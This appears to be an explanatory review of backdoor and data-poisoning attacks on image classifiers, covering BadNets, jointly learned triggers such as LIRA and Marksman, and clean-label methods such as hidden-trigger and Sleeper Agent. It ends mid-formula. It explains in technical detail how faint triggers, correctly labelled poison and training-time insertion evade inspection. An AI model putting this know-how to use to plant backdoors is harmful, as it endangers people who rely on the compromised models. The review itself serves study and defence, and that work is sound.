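# Learned-trigger backdoors and clean-label poisoning: how they work and why they are hard to detect

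## What a backdoor is and how one gets into a model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In these models, the hidden behaviour is usually a wrong answer that the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition system might identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular employee.

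Research on backdoors in neural networks dates from 2017, when several groups showed that such attacks work. In the best known of these early attacks, the researchers designed the trigger by hand and put false labels on the training images that contained it. Later, some researchers used optimisation to find the trigger, and some left every label correct. Each change makes a backdoor harder to detect, for reasons that depend on how ordinary training works.

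### How an image classifier learns

Papers on backdoors often use CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten non-overlapping classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has the other 10,000.

A classifier is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Pixel values go in, one score per class comes out, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. Training then proceeds in small steps. The training program takes a few images, computes the scores and compares them with the labels by means of a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the labelled class a high probability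 and large when it does not. The program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves the weight slightly that way, and goes on to the next few images. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the total loss small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's scores for it.

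The test images then show whether the network has learned anything that carries over to new pictures. In PyTorch's *Training a Classifier* (2017), a tutorial for a widely used software library, a small example network gets 54 percent of the test images right after two passes through the training set, while guessing would get 10 percent. A larger standard network got about 95 percent in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding poisoned training images.

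The formula includes images and their labels but not the reason an image has its label, which matters for backdoors. If a patch of yellow pixels predicts the label "ship" more reliably than the shape of a hull does, using the yellow pixels lowers the loss, and training will push the weights that way.

### BadNets and its fixed patch

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated a backdoor attack, starting with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. They gave the copies a false label of their choice, added them to the training set and trained the network on all the images. The bright pixel or pattern is the trigger. The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to assign to images containing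 the trigger.

Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Every backdoored network gave the false answer on at least 99.9 percent of triggered digits. On digits without the trigger, the networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower.

A backdoored network must both classify images and detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one for each job, with a final layer that lets the trigger detector override the classifier. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user has already fixed the design, but the ordinary design has enough capacity for both jobs. In the digit networks, the researchers found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors) that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger.

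The loss explains why training arrives at such a solution. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split it into a sum over the clean examples and a sum over the poisoned ones:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is an image with the trigger and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its label. Ordinary training lowers both sums at once. Since no clean image carries the trigger, a network can fit the poisoned examples and still fit the clean ones almost as well.

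The same method worked on a more realistic task. Gu and colleagues trained traffic-sign detectors on a set of 8,612 images from US roads. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. Depending on the trigger, the backdoored detectors misclassified between 90 and 94 percent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

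Average accuracy on ordinary signs was 90.0 percent for the clean detector and between 87.1 and 90.2 percent for the backdoored ones. Gu and colleagues call these figures comparable, which is fair for the square and flower triggers but a little generous for the bomb. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. Someone who compared that detector with a clean one class by class might have been suspicious. A user who had only the finished model and an accuracy target would probably have accepted it. The usual check on a new model is its accuracy on held-out images, which do not carry the trigger.

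### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and poisoning rate

A successful backdoor attack has both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

Guo and colleagues count only triggered images "from other classes" because a model that assigns an image to its correct class gives no evidence of a backdoor, even if that class is the attacker's target. A more recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a formula that includes the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, where each class has 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10 percent by that formula and zero by the stricter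 one. The difference is small for an attack that succeeds 95 percent of the time, but it matters when someone reports that a defence has reduced the success rate to almost zero.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, measured against either the whole training set or the target class. For attacks that keep the labels correct, Yang and colleagues give the rate both ways, as 1 percent of the whole CIFAR-10 training set or 10 percent of the target class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images but only 500 per class, so 10 percent of the target class is 0.1 percent of the whole set. Without a stated total, a 10 percent rate on CIFAR-100 could therefore mean 50 images from the target class or 5,000 from the whole set.

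### Two supply routes

An attacker can hand over data or can hand over a model.

On the data route, the victim trains the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who can only slip a few examples into the training set, without knowing the model's design or seeing the rest of the data. About 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of some 600,000, less than 0.01 percent, were enough for an attack success rate above 90 percent. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on the team that collects the images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a version that needs no insider, in which the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a public repository such as GitHub or Hugging Face and the victim downloads it.

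Either way, the victim ends up with the training data, the training procedure and the model. An auditor can look at each image and its label, run a program over the training set to remove suspicious examples, change the training procedure, or test the model afterwards, but does not know what to look for. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume a defender who fully controls training but does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data.

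On the model route, the attacker trains the model and the victim receives it. *BadNets* focuses mainly on this route. A user without enough computing power sends a network design to an outside trainer and gets weights back, or downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. The trainer can use any data with any labels, change the loss, or even set weights by hand. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough.

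Adapting a downloaded model may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent on ordinary signs and 61.6 percent on signs carrying the trigger. For a detector trained without a backdoor, accuracy fell much less, from 72.7 to 70.2 percent. The backdoor survived retraining but was far weaker than in the US detector, where the trigger could cut accuracy to 1.3 percent.

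Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained such models. The most popular repository at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, listed 39. One well-liked model did not match its published checksum, a number computed from a file's contents that changes if anybody alters the file. None of the 24 comments under the model mentioned the mismatch, which is decent evidence that users were not checking. The researchers guessed that the author had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum, so the mismatch is not evidence of an attack. Another 22 models had no checksum.

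An auditor on the model route never sees the training images, so the possible checks depend on how much access the auditor has to the model. An auditor who has the weights can study the network's internal activations, run trusted images through it, and remove or retrain parts of it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which deals with language models, similarly distinguishes a defender who trains the model and sees the data from one who receives only the parameters. *ArcGen* (2025) assumes even less access. The provider keeps the weights private, and the defender has a general idea of what kind of data the provider used but can only send inputs and read the probability of each class.

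Someone who trained a model on poisoned data can run any test that the recipient of a finished model can, and can also inspect the training data. A filter that catches 99 percent of poisoned images doesn't help a recipient who never gets the images. Researchers who report a detection result should therefore specify whether it applies to poisoned training data, finished models, or both.

### False labels and correct ones

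*BadNets* used corrupted-label poisoning, also called dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their correct labels unchanged.

Sometimes an attacker can control the training examples but not their labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses this limit to define clean-label poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks. It gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects suspicious software, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method determine whether the file is labeled malicious.

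Suppose an attacker chooses "ship" as the target class on CIFAR-10 and poisons 500 images. In a corrupted-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to 500 images from other classes, such as frogs, trucks and cats, and changes their labels to "ship". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters 500 of the 5,000 real ship images and leaves their labels alone.

| | 500 images from other classes, relabelled | 500 of the target class's own images, altered |
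|---|---|---|
| Images in the target class afterwards | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| Poisoned share of the target class | 9.1 percent | 10 percent |
| Poisoned share of the whole training set | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| Images that contradict their label | 500 | 0 |

The counts barely distinguish them. (Someone who knows that CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 images per class would notice the extra 500 ships, but a dataset gathered in the wild has no known count per class to check against.) The main difference is in the last row. A frog labeled "ship" is plainly wrong to anyone who looks at it, with or without the trigger, so an inspector can throw it out without knowing what a backdoor is.

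In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) applied a simple detection scheme to a dataset with corrupted labels. Inspecting about 300 images turned up around 20 poisoned ones with visibly wrong labels. Twenty is a small part of most poisoned sets, but it is ample warning that something is wrong with the data. They concluded that an attack meant to get past human inspection would need labels that fit the images.

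In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) observe that the altered ships have no inconsistent label for a person to catch, and that the trained model's accuracy also looks normal because clean test data does not contain the trigger. That leaves only the alteration to find, and the attacker has good reason to keep it small. However, NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that change labels, because a network can already recognise an altered ship by its ordinary features and so relies less on the trigger.

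Correct labels therefore help an attacker only on the data route. An attacker who trains the model does better with false labels, because nobody inspects them and, as Guo and colleagues point out, they are far more efficient. Learned triggers, which are found by optimisation, suit the model route better. Methods such as LIRA update the trigger and the network's weights together, so they require control of the training process. The division is not strict, because an attacker can also learn a trigger on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, and then supply only correctly labelled data.

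*BadNets* used a visible patch and labels that a person could check, so a defender could hope to find either the patch or the wrong labels. What does a defender lose when the trigger is optimised instead of designed by hand, perhaps with a network trained to fit it? If every label in the training set is correct, what can a person or a program still find in the data?

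## Experiments that train the trigger and the model together

The yellow square in *BadNets* looked the same on every image, so anyone who found one triggered image had the trigger. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a defender with a single triggered input can cut out the trigger, use it to build a small dataset and retrain the model until the backdoor stops working. An attacker would therefore prefer triggers that vary.

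### From random patches to generated ones

Salem and colleagues first varied the trigger without learning it. For each image, the training program generated a patch of random pixel values and put it at a random position. They tested this on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). The attack success rate was 100 percent on all three, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by less than two percentage points.

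They then replaced the random draw with a backdoor generating network, a small network that turns a list of random numbers into a patch. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make fake images while another network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Salem and colleagues kept the generator but replaced the discriminator with the model they wanted to backdoor. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss on both clean and patched images, and adjusts the generator to lower the loss on the patched ones. The generator thus comes to produce patches that the model can easily learn, while the model learns to respond to them.

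Attack success was again about 100 percent, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.4 percent, the same as for a model without a backdoor. The gain was modest because random patches had already reached about 100 percent success, so learning the trigger could only recover the point or two of clean accuracy lost with random patches.

On the digits, the generated patches looked nearly alike. Salem and colleagues had expected this, because nothing in the loss rewarded variety. When they added more randomness to the generator, the patches differed and the attack worked just as well. So a learned trigger does not automatically vary from image to image.

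Another version of the generator takes the target class as an extra input, so the attacker can generate a patch for a chosen class, such as "ship" or "frog". With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as possible targets, the backdoored model had 92 percent accuracy on clean images, and nearly every attack succeeded.

These patches were plainly visible, and the generator made them without seeing the image they would go on. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) gave the generator the image as input. They added a diversity loss to push the generator to produce different triggers for different images. They also used a cross-trigger test, which puts one image's trigger on another image, and trained the model so that the misplaced trigger has no effect. A defender who copies a trigger from one image onto others should then see nothing unusual.

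In a public review, a NeurIPS 2020 reviewer complained that the experiments in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* did not compare the method with existing dynamic attacks. The same complaint applies to later papers. The meta-reviewer found the rebuttal decent and accepted the paper as "imperfect but interesting".

### LIRA's objective

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, wrote the search for a trigger and the training of the model as a single optimisation problem, and they added a limit on how visible the trigger may be. Their generator receives an image and computes a faint pattern of noise that covers all of it. The triggered image is the original plus the noise:

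$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x)$$

Here $g_\xi$ is the generator and $\xi$ stands for its weights. The whole problem is:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\alpha\, L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta\, L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)),\, \eta(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\xi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\xi \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),\, \eta(y_i)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(T_\xi(x),\, x\big) \le \epsilon$$

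The term with $\alpha$ is the ordinary training loss on clean inputs, which keeps the classifier accurate enough for a customer to accept.

The term with $\beta$ is the loss on triggered inputs. The function $\eta$ maps an image's true label to the label the attacker wants. If the attacker's only target class is "ship", $\eta$ returns "ship" for every label, and the term is small when the classifier labels every triggered image a ship. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each loss counts. Doan and colleagues found that the balance between them affected which task the classifier learned sooner but had little effect on its final performance.

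The loss has the same two parts as in *BadNets*, but the triggered images come from the generator instead of being fixed before training. The condition on $\xi^*(\theta)$ requires the generator to be the one that is best at making the classifier, with its current weights $\theta$, assign images to the target class.

The last condition limits how far the triggered image can be from the original. Doan and colleagues measure this distance, $d$, as the largest change to any single pixel value, so no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, a small number that the attacker picks. This rules out a patch, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

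The bound makes the problem hard because it keeps an image of a frog and its triggered copy almost identical. The classifier still has to label the original a frog and the copy a ship. Ordinary training discourages this, since a good classifier gives nearly identical images the same label.

### Why the two networks take turns

The best trigger and the best classifier weights depend on each other. A faint pattern works as a trigger only if it moves an image across one of the classifier's boundaries between classes, and the classifier needs to recognise that pattern without changing how it classifies other images. When either the classifier or the network that produces the trigger changes, the other has to be updated to match.

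According to Doan and colleagues, each update to the generator in effect gives the classifier a new and harder batch of poisoned images. The classifier shifts its decision boundaries to fit them, which may reduce its accuracy on clean images. The researchers compare this process to training a GAN.

LIRA's training resembles a GAN's more in procedure than in aims. A GAN's generator improves by making the discriminator wrong, whereas in LIRA's formula the generator and classifier both lower the loss on triggered images. Their aims conflict over clean images, which only the classifier's loss includes. A follow-up paper, *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021), describes much the same conflict. The classifier needs to treat clean images of a class alike, while the generator needs to push altered copies of them into a different class.

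LIRA also has some of the training problems that GANs are known for. If the generator and classifier alternate updates quickly, training can take very long or get stuck. In one such failure, the loss on triggered images drops to almost zero early, and the classifier then improves only slowly on clean images. Doan and colleagues therefore keep the generator fixed while the classifier takes many steps, and then update the generator.

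That was enough on MNIST, but on the other datasets the classifier's clean accuracy still fell short of an ordinary model's. Doan and colleagues think this is because those datasets take longer to learn. An ordinary classifier needs two or three passes through MNIST to reach its best accuracy and several hundred through the others, and a trigger that keeps changing disturbs training throughout. They therefore stop updating the generator after a while and spend the rest of the training on the classifier alone, using clean images and images carrying the now fixed trigger function.

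LIRA trains the trigger generator and the classifier together only early on, which produces a generator whose patterns are both faint and learnable. For most of its training, the classifier learns from a trigger that no longer changes, much as the classifier in *BadNets* did.

### Results on four datasets

Doan and colleagues compared LIRA with the strongest hand-designed attack they knew of, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), which uses a slight, uneven warp of the image as its trigger. Nguyen and Tran generated one warp at random before training and applied it to every triggered image.

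The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of everyday things, with 500 training images per class). Both attacks used the same classifier designs. Doan and colleagues ran each attack first with a single target class and then with shifted labels, where a trigger makes the classifier label every image as the class after its own. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent.

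| Dataset | *WaNet*, one target | LIRA, one target | *WaNet*, shifted labels | LIRA, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 95 | 99 / 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 94 |
| GTSRB | 99 / 98 | 99 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 99 / 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57 / 99 | 58 / 100 | 58 / 58 | 58 / 59 |

With one target, both attacks succeed almost every time, and Doan and colleagues report about the same clean accuracy as for a classifier trained without a trigger. LIRA leads by one or two points, but the results are single figures with no spread across repeated runs, so a one-point difference means little.

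The attack's 59 percent success rate on Tiny ImageNet is probably low because the classifier is inaccurate, rather than because the backdoor is weak. To move an image to the next class, the model first has to identify the image's true class. It does this correctly for only 58 percent of clean images, so the attack can hardly do much better.

Doan and colleagues seem to have tested the baseline attack, *WaNet*, fairly, which matters because researchers who propose an attack may run competing ones poorly. Their results for *WaNet* are within about a point of Nguyen and Tran's own on all three datasets that the papers share. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran reported 94.15 percent clean accuracy and 99.55 percent attack success.

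Other researchers got more mixed results with LIRA. In *DSA*, Wang, Li and Wong (2026) trained it on the same four datasets as a comparison for their own attack, using the official code and default settings. On MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, every triggered image was classified as the target class, and clean accuracy was in line with the other attacks they ran. (Their Tiny ImageNet classifier, a larger and more modern network, reached 84 percent.) On CIFAR-10, attack success was 95.2 percent and clean accuracy was 88.2 percent. The *BadNets* models in the same experiments had clean accuracies between 91.3 and 92.1 percent and attack success of almost exactly 100 percent.

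On the traffic signs, Wang, Li and Wong report attack success of 95.4 percent and clean accuracy of 8.14 percent. No one would deploy a model that misreads nine signs in ten, so the backdoor would be useless. The low accuracy looks more like a failed training run than a missing digit. When they retrained the model on clean images in three ways, it scored between 39 and 58 percent, while most other attacks' models stayed around 90.

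They had little reason to optimize a rival method, so this is not strong evidence against LIRA. But it suggests that the high success rate is easier to reproduce than the undamaged clean accuracy, which fits Doan and colleagues' account of where the training is delicate.

### What a learned trigger changes

If a random patch or a fixed warp already achieved nearly 100 percent attack success, the reason to learn a trigger is to make it very faint and different for each image, as LIRA does.

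The generator computes its noise from the image, so a defender who recovers the noise from one triggered frog has only the noise for that frog. This weakens any defence that looks for a pixel pattern shared by all the triggered images. The attacker can keep the generator itself secret, because it never has to leave the attacker's computer.

LIRA's formula allows the trigger to vary from image to image but does not require it. LIRA has no counterpart to the diversity loss or the cross-trigger test in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, and Salem and colleagues' digit experiment showed that a generator may produce nearly the same trigger every time if nothing discourages it. The sample images in the LIRA paper show noise that follows the picture, which is some evidence that the triggers differ, but little evidence of how well one image's noise would work on another.

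Doan and colleagues put the size of the change at between a thousandth and a two-hundredth of the input, and they had to amplify the noise 500 times to make it visible in print. In the *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues tightened the bound on the change to less than half the value used in the main experiments, and the attack still worked almost perfectly. People who tried to pick out the altered images did about as well as chance.

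Such small changes can work because LIRA trains the classifier to respond to them. The noise takes its form from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, using optimisation, to make an ordinary classifier err. Adversarial examples have to exploit mistakes the classifier already makes, whereas LIRA adjusts the classifier's weights to suit the trigger.

Faint triggers are harder to use in the physical world. Gu and colleagues could trigger their backdoor by sticking a Post-it on a real stop sign and photographing it. Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images on a screen and found that the backdoor still responded almost every time. Doan and colleagues report no such test for LIRA, and noise this small would probably not survive being printed and photographed. An attacker would then have to alter the image digitally, between the camera and the model.

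Even saving the image might erase a very small change, because an ordinary image file stores each colour at one of 256 levels. If the fractions above refer to the full brightness range, a change of a two-hundredth is about one level, but a change of a thousandth could be lost when software rounds the values. The published experiments don't settle whether this happens.

### Later methods and their comparisons

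The follow-up to LIRA adds a constraint on the representation, the vector of internal activations that a network computes for an input, so that triggered and clean images have similar representations as well as looking alike. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, 2022) also restricts the representation during training.

*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) lets the attacker choose the target class after training, whereas LIRA fixes it beforehand. Its generator takes an image and a class and returns a version of the image that the model will assign to that class. The attacker can make the model classify the same stop sign as a speed-limit sign on one occasion and a yield sign on another. The objective is close to LIRA's, except that the triggered loss covers every wrong class an image could be assigned to. It also rewards the generator for using all of the small change it is allowed to make, so that the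 pattern spreads over the image instead of shrinking to a few pixels.

The Marksman paper reports that no suitable baseline existed, so it compares its attack with three new ones that use hand-designed patches, reflections or warps, with a separate trigger for each class. With triggers on 10 percent of the training images, Marksman succeeded at least 99.7 percent of the time on all four datasets and reduced clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. The baselines' success rates ranged from almost zero to 80 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the patches succeeded 0.3 percent of the time, no better than chance.

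Part of the reason is that two hundred separate patches have to share the poisoned images, so the model rarely sees each one, while a generator can reuse what it has learned for one class on another. When Doan and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images to 50 percent, all three baselines succeeded at least 84 percent of the time, and the warps at least 90 percent. But the baselines lost clean accuracy, by as much as 15 points for the reflections on Tiny ImageNet.

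The baselines are also the weakest part of the comparison. Marksman describes its attack as the first that can send an input to any class, but two years earlier Salem and colleagues had a generator that took the target class as an input, which would have been the natural baseline. LIRA tentatively claims to be the first method to learn both the trigger and the model, although Salem and colleagues had trained the two jointly in 2020. In the attack experiments, LIRA was compared only with a hand-designed warp and Marksman only with hand-designed triggers, so neither was tested against an earlier learned trigger.

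As a result, these papers provide less evidence about joint optimisation than they could. LIRA differs from *WaNet* both in learning its trigger and in adding noise instead of warping the image, so comparing their results cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Marksman's advantage over a separate patch for each class may come from joint training or simply from using a generator.

In one Marksman experiment, Doan, Lao and Li trained a generator together with one classifier, froze the generator, and used it to poison the training set for a new classifier, which had either the same design or a different one and started from scratch. The attack succeeded at least 99.1 percent of the time in all eight combinations on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger therefore does not depend on one particular set of weights, since a model that was not used to train the trigger learns it almost as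 well. This suggests that joint training matters mainly as a way of finding a learnable pattern. The researchers suspect a link with adversarial examples, which often fool models other than the one they were made for, but they did not test the idea.

In attack papers, the people who design the attack also choose the datasets, the baselines and usually the defences. LIRA's experiments show that a model can have high clean accuracy and a nearly invisible backdoor, but such experiments cannot establish that the same method would work on a different task, that a defender with other tools would miss the backdoor, or that anyone has used the method outside a laboratory. LIRA's images are also small, at most 64 pixels on a side for the classifiers in the main comparison.

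### A backdoor without a poisoned dataset

Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and delivers it to a customer. Nguyen and Tran assume the same for *WaNet*, so they leave out defences that examine training data, which they say do not apply. Doan and colleagues did try such a filter on LIRA, but noted that it did not match their threat model.

Even if a supplier shares its dataset, the dataset may contain only unaltered images with correct labels. LIRA's objective includes every training image twice, once as it is and once with the trigger added. The training program computes the triggered copies during training, so nobody has to save them. During the joint stage, these copies change whenever the generator does.

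If a customer demands the training data along with the model, the supplier can hand over the exact files it used. The customer could inspect every image, run every published filter, and correctly conclude that the data is clean, because the training program introduced the backdoor. To find the backdoor by examining how the model was trained, the customer would need to inspect that program and have some assurance that it is the one the supplier ran. Retraining on the same files with a trusted program would produce a clean model, but a customer with the resources to do that might not have needed the supplier.

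For the same reason, the poisoning rate, the usual measure of how much an attacker has tampered with the data, no longer works. Wang, Li and Wong compare most attacks at fixed poisoning rates but report LIRA separately, because the ideas of a poisoning rate and poisoned data do not directly apply when the attacker optimises the trigger during training. Marksman does give rates, of 10 and 50 percent, but in joint training these describe the mix of clean and triggered images that the model sees, not the share of bad files in a dataset that someone could inspect.

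*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attacks image encoders, networks that learn from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a useful representation. Customers download an encoder and train a small classifier on top of it for their own task, which the attacker does not know in advance. As in LIRA, the attacker alternates between training a trigger generator and training the network, in this case the encoder. The training moves the representation of a triggered image towards that of the attacker's target class.

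A customer in this position can audit the labelled images used to train the final classifier, but those images contain no triggers. The backdoor is in the encoder, and the classifier inherits it from there. The researchers note that the attack applies only to customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

An auditor can sometimes inspect the poisoned data even when the attacker optimises the trigger and a model jointly. Salem and colleagues usually assume that the attacker controls training, but they also consider one who can only poison the training set. Marksman's frozen generator produced a poisoned dataset, on which other classifiers then trained. A victim who trains on such a dataset can inspect its images, which would help a good deal in Marksman's case because the poisoned images carry false labels. An attacker therefore has a reason to make the labels correct as well, as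 in COMBAT, a later method that learns a trigger for poisoned images whose labels are all true.

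## Experiments with poisoned data whose labels are correct

A network can recognise a correctly labelled ship by its hull and the water around it, so it can predict the label without relying on an attacker's patch. When a frog is labelled "ship", the patch is the only feature that fits the label.

*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 poisoned images. The attack succeeded 88.12 percent of the time when those images had false labels and 2.60 percent of the time when their labels were correct. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the correct-label version with a hundred times as many poisoned images, and it still succeeded only 5.49 percent of the time. An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore needs something better than a patch on randomly chosen images.

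### Images that are hard to learn

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry reasoned that a network would rely on the trigger if the rest of the image was hard to classify. They altered images of the target class in two ways before adding the trigger patch. The first used a GAN to blend each image slightly towards another class. The second added an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate model, that made the image hard for a network to classify but still easy for a person to recognise. They kept both changes small enough that every altered image they inspected still matched its label.

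The adversarial version worked much better than the plain patch. With 75 poisoned images, or 1.5 percent of the target class, its attack success exceeded 50 percent for half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The plain patch exceeded 50 percent for only one class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned.

Turner, Tsipras and Madry also checked whether the attack worked for the reason they had given. They measured the network's loss on the poisoned images during training, both with and without the patch. The loss was low on the patched images, often lower than on clean images, but stayed high to the end of training when the patch was removed. The network had learned to classify these images by the patch and had learned little from their content. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the trained model misclassified every clean image of that class.

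Another of their experiments shows that the poisoned images must keep some of their original content. Adding a little random noise to these images made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it weaker. They argue that a network trained on very noisy images learns to use the patch only when the image has no other useful features, whereas at test time the patch has to outweigh a clear image of a frog. Adversarial perturbations leave strong features that point to the wrong class, so the network learns to follow the patch even against other evidence.

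Some images are hard to learn even when unaltered. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) looked for them by running the target class through a pretrained network and picking the images whose representations were farthest from the others. They think false labels are so effective for the same reason, since a frog labelled "ship" is very unlike the other images in the ship class.

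Adding a BadNets patch to 10 percent of the target class's images in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 45.01 percent when the images were chosen at random and about 92 percent when the odd ones were chosen. Choosing odd images also raised the success rates of two other hand-designed triggers, from 37.55 to 60.86 percent for a blended-in picture and from 60.54 to 85.42 percent for SIG, a pattern of faint stripes.

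The best selection raised the patch's success on German traffic signs only from 5.80 to 10.91 percent. The ready-made networks were trained on everyday photographs, so they may be bad at identifying unusual photographs of traffic signs. Photographs of one sign also vary less than photographs of ships, which may leave fewer unusual ones to choose from.

### Training data without the trigger

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Yasur, Lederer and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 methods for image classifiers, first divides the methods by whether the poisoned images contain the trigger. In the attacks described above, the images do contain it, so an inspector who knew what the patch looked like could search for it. In a trigger-free attack, the patch first appears when the attacker uses the backdoor.

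Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, achieved this by matching representations. Suppose the attacker wants frogs with a patch to count as ships. The attacker takes a ship image $t$ and a patched frog $\tilde{s}$, and looks for an image $z$ that solves

$$\min_z \big\| f(z) - f(\tilde{s}) \big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z - t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

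where $f$ is the representation that a pretrained network computes. The condition keeps every pixel of $z$ close to the ship, so a person sees a ship and the label is correct. To the network, $z$ resembles the patched frog. When the victim trains a classifier on $z$ and its label, the boundary between the classes moves, and patched frogs end up on the side of the ships.

Saha and colleagues tested this on victims who download a pretrained network and retrain its last layer to tell two classes apart. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The retrained model's accuracy on patched images of the other class was 43.7 percent, compared with 98.7 percent for a clean model. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 98.2 percent. BadNets, which uses false labels and a visible patch, reduced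 accuracy on patched images to 42.4 percent in the same set-up, so hiding the patch barely weakened the attack.

However, the method relies on the victim's network computing nearly the same representation as the attacker's. In a variant of the experiment, retraining three layers instead of one raised the victim's accuracy on patched images from 50.4 to 64.6 percent. The attack also worked much better when the patched images all came from one chosen class. In a task with 20 classes, it succeeded on 69.3 percent of those images, but on only 30.7 percent when the images could come from any class.

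A victim who trains a network from scratch has no fixed representation for the attacker to match. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, tried the hidden-trigger attack on such victims, and it succeeded about 4 percent of the time. Their own method matches gradients, which training uses to decide which way to move each weight. An attacker would like the network to move towards classifying patched frogs as ships, but cannot put mislabelled frogs in the training set. Sleeper Agent instead alters the ships so that training on them moves the weights in that same direction. It minimises

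$$1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

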